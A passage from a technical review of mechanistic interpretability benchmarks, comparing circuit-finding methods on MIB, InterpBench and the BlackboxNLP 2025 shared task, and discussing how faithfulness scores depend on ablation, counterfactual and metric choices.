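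| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, neurons | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.33 / 1.87 | 0.67 / 0.26 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.64 / 0.36 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 | – | – |

Integrated gradients over inputs had the best average on both scores. The learned mask, which gradient descent trains to keep the model's output while cutting connections, was close behind on CMD for the names task. It needed too much memory for the larger models. Its CPR on GPT-2 was 0.97, well below the 2.30 of exact patching but close to the score of about 1 that a perfect copy of the model at every size would get. Information flow routes, which links components whose vectors are similar and makes no interventions,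 was often close to random.

Circuits made of neurons had poor CMD everywhere, probably because their connections add so much to circuit size. They had the best CPR of all on the color questions for Llama, but their score of 1.87 means the circuits greatly exaggerated the model's preference.

Attribution patching on Qwen's names task shows how much the choice of connections matters. It had a CMD of 0.15 but a CPR no better than random. A set of circuits with a CMD of 0.15 must have a CPR of at least 0.85, so the two results came from different circuits. The circuits built from connections with the largest absolute scores worked fairly well, while those built from the highest signed scores failed.

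Exact patching surprisingly does worse than its own approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They add that it measures the effect of ablating each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating thousands at once. Suppose two heads supply the same signal, and the preference for "Mary" is the sum of their outputs, capped at 1. Each head outputs 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual. Ablating either head leaves the preference at 1, so exact patching gives both a score of 0, and a circuit without them loses the behavior. Integrated gradients over inputs raises both outputs together from 0 to 1. The preference responds to each head only during the first half of that increase, so each head scores 0.5.

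This toy case can't be the full explanation, because ordinary attribution patching would also give both heads a score of 0, yet it beat exact patching on Qwen. The learned mask accounts for many connections together, but it still wasn't the best method overall.

Circuits found by ablating with counterfactual values also did better than circuits found by ablating with average values, as expected when the final test uses counterfactual values. Newer methods have improved on these baselines. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a method called RelP, which changes how the gradients pass through the network, had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two.

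### The shared task: averaging scores and dropping unstable connections

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit half of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which Arad and colleagues describe. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a learned mask, and it had the highest CPR on GPT-2's names task, at 2.43. Arad and colleagues compare this with 2.30 for exact patching, but that figure matches the result on MIB's public test set, whereas the entries were scored on the private one. Exact patching had scored 2.39 on the private set, so the gain was small. The gain was larger on Qwen's names task, where the entry scored 1.88 and the best baseline 1.73.

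Nikankin and colleagues kept the attribution scores but changed how they used them to choose connections. Because some connections help on one sample of the training data and hurt on another, they drew repeated samples and dropped connections whose scores changed sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections with positive scores. These changes matched or slightly improved the best CMD on several tasks but did worse on Llama's color questions, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

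Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. Their method did well on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but on Qwen's names task its CMD was 0.57, not far from random. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best and that the best choice depends on the metric. The teams left many combinations of model and task untested, and none compared running times.

### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

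Faithfulness can't show whether a method found the right connections. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Earlier researchers had used Tracr, which compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero, unlike the weights of any trained network.

InterpBench trains ordinary-looking networks to follow a chosen algorithm. It assigns each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. During training, it makes the same interchange intervention in the algorithm and the network, and penalizes any difference between their outputs.

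A network can pass these swaps even if units outside the circuit affect its output. Suppose the algorithm returns 3x + 2 and assigns the whole calculation to unit 1. A network could compute 3x + 2 in unit 1 and x in both units 2 and 3, then return unit 1 plus unit 2 minus unit 3. It would give the right answer and pass every swap on unit 1, but swapping unit 2 alone would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty that trains components outside the circuit to have no effect when swapped. They trained their 16 main networks until each passed every swap, inside and outside the circuit, on validation data.

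A method's score is its AUROC for telling connections in the circuit from those outside it. ACDC, a slow method that ablates connections one at a time from the output backwards, did significantly better on the 16 main networks than ordinary attribution patching and a mask learned over components. Integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. An earlier comparison on a handful of circuits had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and this kind of learned mask.

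MIB includes one network of this kind, trained on the names task, and its results don't line up neatly with the faithfulness scores:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
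| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on faithfulness and information flow routes did badly, but here the two tie. Average values beat counterfactual values, the reverse of the CMD result. Exact patching scores well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it tended to rank the true connections below the others. These differences may not mean much, because they come from only one network. Random scores averaged 0.44 rather than 0.5 over three attempts, which gives some idea of the noise.

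The networks in InterpBench are tiny, and each does one simple task, whereas a language model has many circuits that share components. Gupta and colleagues treat their benchmark as a worst-case check because they reason that a method that fails on these networks will not be faithful in a large model. This may be too strict for gradient methods. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because of the training, so a gradient method could fail here and still work in an ordinary model.

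The answer key also depends on the intervention used to create it. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros instead, components outside the circuit did too.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

The same dependence affects circuits in ordinary models. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand for the names task in GPT-2 Small, which had a published faithfulness of 87%. They varied whether they ablated components or connections, whether they used average or counterfactual values, and whether they ablated every token position or only those outside the circuit. Depending on these choices, faithfulness could be above 100% or below 0%. Median faithfulness was well over 100%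 when they ablated connections at specific positions, the combination closest to the original hypothesis.

Even the choice to average before or after dividing changes the result. Suppose the full model scores the correct name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Averaging the two ratios gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for GPT-2 varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands.

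An example from Miller and colleagues shows why no single ablation setting is correct. A compiled network computes what share of the preceding characters are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with zeros breaks the network, which suggests that the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, which suggests that it doesn't. Earlier work used zeros to define the reference circuit, then tested three search methods that used or approximated replacement with values from another input. All three appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuit using the same kind of ablation as the methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

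For the names task, the choice determines what the circuit has to explain. If the ablation uses zeros, the circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If it uses values from the Bob sentence, which also calls for a name, the circuit only has to explain why the name is Mary. MIB fixes the counterfactual and the ablation for everyone, so its scores apply to that version of the task.

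### Circuits that fail statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether published circuits have the properties one would expect of an ideal circuit. They used three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
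- Minimality: removing any connection matters more than removing one from an irrelevant path added at random.

Two circuits in compiled networks passed all three tests. In small transformers, the circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small, the names circuit and one for choosing a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", failed all three. About 20% of the connections in the names circuit, and half of those in the year circuit, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

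A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still closely match the model. If the model's preference were 4.0 on every prompt and the circuit's were 3.9, the circuit's faithfulness could be 97.5%, but it would fail because the model's preference was always higher. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues conclude that published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

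They also warn against judging a circuit only by the damage from removing it. With counterfactual values, ablating either of the GPT-2 circuits did more harm than ablating the entire model.

### Whether different circuits describe the same mechanism

A possible reply is that the circuits vary but the mechanism doesn't. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits that detect repeated stretches in protein models, with several kinds of counterfactual input. Circuits found with one kind stayed about as faithful when tested with another, and the kind of input affected their size more than the mechanism they captured. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task and, as Mahale summarizes it, found structurally different circuits that carried out the same computation.

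Mahale combined published choices of search method, ablation, counterfactual, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed into 15,840 analyses of the names task in GPT-2 Small. Just under half produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the computation and how widely it is spread. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. Of the two most common statements, one placed the computation in early layers and the other in late layers.

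Much of this disagreement came from comparing large circuits with small ones. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. The search therefore finds circuits that agree more than random ones do, but two competent researchers could still report different locations for the same behavior. The circuits also behaved differently. After accounting for overall accuracy, whether one circuit got a prompt right hardly predicted whether another did.

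These findings can be compatible. Different inputs may lead to different routes through one mechanism when the analysis is held fixed, while changing the ablation or metric changes what the circuit has to explain. Part of the instability also comes from how the model responds to individual inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that scores vary from input to input even when researchers compute them exactly, though it leaves open whether a stable core exists despite this variation.

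Researchers should therefore report a circuit score with the ablation, counterfactual and metric used, and preferably with results under other choices of these. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several diagnostics separately because they may not agree. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behavior, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

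### What each kind of test locates, changes and counts as success

| | Circuits | Attributes and variables | Steering | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the method has to find | components and connections that carry out a task | the part of an activation that holds one value | a change to activations that produces a concept or behavior | words for a neuron, latent or function chosen in advance |
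| What the experimenter changes | everything outside the circuit | the proposed feature | activations while the model writes | usually the input, sometimes the neuron |
| What stays as it was | the circuit's own connections | the rest of the activation | the user's request | usually the network |
| Whether a part gets a meaning | no | yes, from the hypothesis | yes, from the requested concept | yes, from the description |
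| What counts as success | the original behavior survives | the output changes as predicted | the text shows the concept and is still good | the words predict activations, outputs or effects |

Circuit and variable tests both replace values in the model with values from a counterfactual input. In a circuit test, the experimenter replaces nearly all of them and hopes the answer stays "Mary", while in a test on RAVEL, the experimenter replaces one feature and hopes "Europe" becomes "Asia". It is easy to cheat on RAVEL by choosing a feature that does nothing, which still gets half the marks, and on a circuit test by including the whole model in the circuit, which makes it perfectly faithful. MIB has to count connections because of this second way to cheat.

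In the names task, a circuit can be faithful without explaining how its heads work. A good circuit for GPT-2 Small would include the four heads that make the repeated name less likely. These heads could track which name occurs twice (John) or where it first occurred (second in the list). Replacing the second "John" with "Bob" removes both clues, so a circuit with these heads can be equally faithful whichever clue they use.

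Separating the position and identity signals requires a different counterfactual, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", which repeats the same name as the original prompt but lists it first. The evidence for both signals in the causal variable track came from swaps of this kind. When Mueller and colleagues could assign only whole heads to each signal, position fitted best with three of the four heads and identity with the other one, a distinction that a list of connections does not record.

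The opposite gap appears in the multiple-choice tasks. At the best layer in Gemma-2, DAS isolated the position of the correct option 93% of the time on the color questions, where the prompt states the answer, and 88% of the time on the easy science questions, such as how a tiger gets its stripes.

A model can answer the color question by matching a word, but the tiger question requires some knowledge of inheritance. The hypothesised algorithm is still the same for both tasks, and it finds the answer's position by looking up the question in a table of correct positions. The scores are evidence that the model represents and uses this position, but they would be the same whether it found the position through knowledge, elimination or a superficial cue in the wording.

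Researchers would like circuits whose parts have tested meanings. Mueller and colleagues note that DAS features don't fit directly into current methods for finding circuits. Researchers can build a circuit from SAE latents, which gives each part a candidate label, but those labels need the same checks as any other neuron description.
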